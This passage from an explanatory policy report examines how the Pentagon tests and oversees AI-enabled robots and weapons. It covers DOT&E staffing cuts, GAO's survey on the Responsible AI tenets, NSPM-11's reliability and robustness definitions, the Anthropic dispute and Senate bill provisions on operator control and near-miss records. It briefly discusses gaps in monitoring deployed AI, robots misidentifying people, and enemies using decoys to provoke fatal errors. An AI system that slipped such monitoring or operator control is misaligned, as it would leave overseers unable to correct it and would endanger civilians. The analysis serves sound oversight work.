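Fast-track purchases are a more serious problem for robots. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. In 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, yet in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An army that wanted a generalist robot quickly might well buy it this way. If the robot were as likely as the average fast-track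 programme to be on the list, its chance would be about one in seven. A large or controversial programme would have a better chance than a small programme to buy water-hauling robots.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. GAO's findings, which it presented to Congress as preliminary, are stronger evidence that the office lost capacity than that tests got worse. Nobody has publicly traced a defective weapon in soldiers' hands to the cut. Such a link would take time to appear, since a weapon tested in 2026 may not see combat for years. POGO found that the office had removed the menu of its annual reports from its public web page, which may also make a link harder for outsiders to find.

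A conventional truck needs one major evaluation and perhaps a few more after upgrades. The hypothetical robot, with four releases a year and a growing list of approved jobs, would need evaluators all the time. They would have to judge whether its simulator is accurate, whether its tests match current use, and whether a new model differs enough to need more trials. Cutting the office by half therefore weakens oversight of the robot more than oversight of the truck, even if both stay on the list.

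### Do AI projects follow the department's guidelines?

Another GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, covers the Pentagon's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which a 2021 memo set out. They encourage, among other things, verification and real-time monitoring of AI in use. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these results:

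- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Most of the projects had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are guidance from a memo, without the force of a department instruction. An official who ignores them has therefore not necessarily broken a rule.

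Ten projects are also a small part of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The answers on monitoring are still worrying for a robot that changes every three months, because a programme that has not decided who will watch the robot in service may not notice when its behaviour changes.

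In February 2026, the division that helps projects apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO thought further hiring unlikely. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and to clarify its oversight bodies' responsibilities and meeting schedules, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October.

A 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice is also behind schedule. By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks, or 55 per cent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Its target was 76 per cent by the end of the 2025 budget year. GAO also found that the department counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether projects were applying the tenets.

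### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also orders several pieces of work that could help testers.

| What officials must produce | Who is responsible | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update to Directive 3000.09 | The Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 | Not specified, though earlier versions were public |
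| A plan for access to computing, including an AI test range | Two White House offices, with the agencies | 3 September 2026 | Not specified |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | The Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

No update to the directive had appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline. The other two items are harder to judge from outside. Officials could have delivered the test methods on time in a classified document that robot makers without access to the government's secure networks cannot read. The September deadline covers only the plan for the range, and building the range depends on funding from Congress.

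The test methods may also be of limited use for robots. The NSA specialises in intercepting communications and protecting computer networks, and the memorandum asks for methods to verify and sustain "high-security AI systems". Those methods could help testers confirm that nobody has tampered with the invented robot's weights, but they are less likely to cover whether the robot mistakes a puddle for the edge of the road.

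The memorandum requires the department to review the directive every year. The first two versions were a decade apart, so an annual review could correct problems such as the undefined word "algorithms" sooner. But the rules could also change partway through a programme. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, for example, could change between test planning and the fielding review, so each new version would need to specify what happens to approvals already granted or in progress.

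One provision addresses retraining more directly than the directive does. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If new weights count as a material modification, the maker of the invented robot could not send its quarterly release straight to the platoon. The government would have to approve the release first, and could require new tests before doing so. As with the directive, it is hard to decide how large a change must be to count.

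### A definition that reaches beyond the envelope

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". That fits existing test doctrine, because the given conditions can be the operational envelope. Robustness is more demanding because it means maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

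The difference can be written out. Let D be the conditions inside the envelope and E some set of conditions outside it. The two requirements are then roughly

reliability: P(robot does its job | D) ≥ r

robustness: P(robot performs acceptably | E) ≥ q

Testers know D from the envelope and can get r from the programme's requirements. For robustness, the memorandum does not specify E, q or what "acceptably" means, so someone still has to decide them. For E, the conditions outside the envelope, a maker could choose light frost and a sceptical tester could choose a blizzard.

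The definition requires only "a level of performance", which need not be the full level. Suppose the envelope for the supply run excludes snow, but it starts snowing on the way. The robot could reasonably be allowed to arrive late or to stop and call for help, as long as it does not hit anyone. If testers ran it 299 times in snow without a serious failure, they could rule out a serious failure rate above 1 in 100 in similar snow. But they would learn little about how it handles a flooded road. Testers cannot cover every condition outside the envelope, so they cannot establish robustness in the memorandum's full sense, only support it for the conditions they name.

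The memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure reliability, confidentiality, integrity, availability and interoperability, but leaves robustness off that list. A programme could therefore argue that it must design for robustness but need not demonstrate it. Still, the requirement applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers the unarmed robot that searches the school.

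### The dispute with Anthropic over reliability

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, refused to drop a restriction on using them in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on research to make the models more reliable. The Congressional Research Service covers the dispute in a separate paper.

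The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in reply that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon did not claim in its reply that the models were ready. Hegseth had argued in a January speech, quoted by NPR, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

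The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide when the models are reliable enough, and less about how reliable they were. Neither statement gave a failure rate or proposed a test to settle the matter. Amodei's judgment deserves some weight because a developer has seen its models fail in ways that buyers have not, and because the company stood to lose business by refusing. But "not reliable enough" is incomplete without a task and a limit, since a model might be adequate for recognising tanks in open desert long before it is adequate for clearing a school.

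Hegseth's argument has a similar gap, because weighing the risks of delay against those of failure requires an estimate of how often the weapon fails. Under the 2023 directive, the officials who approve an autonomous weapon are supposed to have that evidence before it is fielded. A maker's warning should prompt them to examine the tests more closely, but the directive does not give the maker a veto.

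Just over three months after Amodei's statement, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. This would protect a platoon whose supplier objects to a mission halfway through a campaign, but it would also remove a safeguard. If the maker of the invented robot discovered that its latest release mistakes crutches for rifles, the company could warn the army but could not switch the robots off. The army would need somebody on duty who understands the warning and has the authority to act on it.

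### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revised directive shortened testing or sped up fielding (Gallego, 2026). His six questions concern friendly fire, harm to civilians, briefings for allies, staff assigned to prevent civilian harm, and enemies who might deliberately provoke an accident.

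That last risk gives an enemy another reason to use painted signs and decoys, since it might trick a robot into hurting local people so that the host country restricts American bases. One rare failure would be enough if the enemy could reproduce it in front of a camera, so a low average failure rate would offer little protection. Gallego did not ask how many weapons had gone through senior review or what evidence had satisfied the reviewers. He requested answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him about a week after he sent the letter.

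The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 budget year, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing and evaluation. The review currently rests on a directive, which Hegseth or a successor can rewrite. If it became law, only Congress could remove it. The provisions largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

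The draft would also require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Developers could meet this requirement with locks and monitors that work outside the model. A requirement to keep records of "target selection data and logic" would be harder to meet with a robot controlled by a single network. The robot could store its camera images, the order it received and its movements, but not a readable record of why it chose one person over another. The requirement would therefore favour designs with an explicit list of objects and a separate planner, unless officials accepted a model's written explanation as a record of its logic.

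Another provision would create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so analysts can use them to detect sooner that a robot is getting worse. Suppose robots hurt a bystander once in 10,000 runs but come dangerously close once in 100. In 1,000 runs, testers would expect about ten near misses and probably no injuries. If a new release produced 30 near misses in the next 1,000 runs, they would have good reason to withdraw it before anyone was hurt. The comparison requires counting runs as well as incidents, and it works only if soldiers report near misses that they could easily keep to themselves.

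The draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If both took effect, DOT&E would take on this added legal duty with far less money, and would probably have to rely more on the services' own evaluations.

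All of this comes from a committee's draft, and the full Senate and the House can change or remove any of it before it becomes law. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revised directive because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw a useful role for Congress in protecting human judgment over the use of force. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, warned that any policy could be out of date within six months. That is a reason to put the duty to test into law and leave the methods to guidance that officials can revise.

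Congress has also asked for a broader policy. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Section 1535 requires a Pentagon committee to report by 31 January 2027 on how the department will evaluate, adopt and govern advanced AI. The committee's leaders will be the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can waive senior reviews, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in them. Their report could explain how the department would evaluate a model that can attempt tasks nobody listed.

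### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They intend to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about giving the command authority to buy equipment and some other powers of a military service. If Congress does not act, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

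The published details of the plan do not cover testing or weapon approval. Directive 3000.09 applies across the department, so the command would have to follow it, but if the command bought its own robots, it could become less clear who has to test them. The 2023 directive assigns most verification and testing to the service that owns the weapon, and the Army has a test agency for that work. A new command would have to use an existing agency or set up its own. If it used the Army's, one office could buy the invented robot and another could test it, with testers whose careers do not depend on fielding it quickly.
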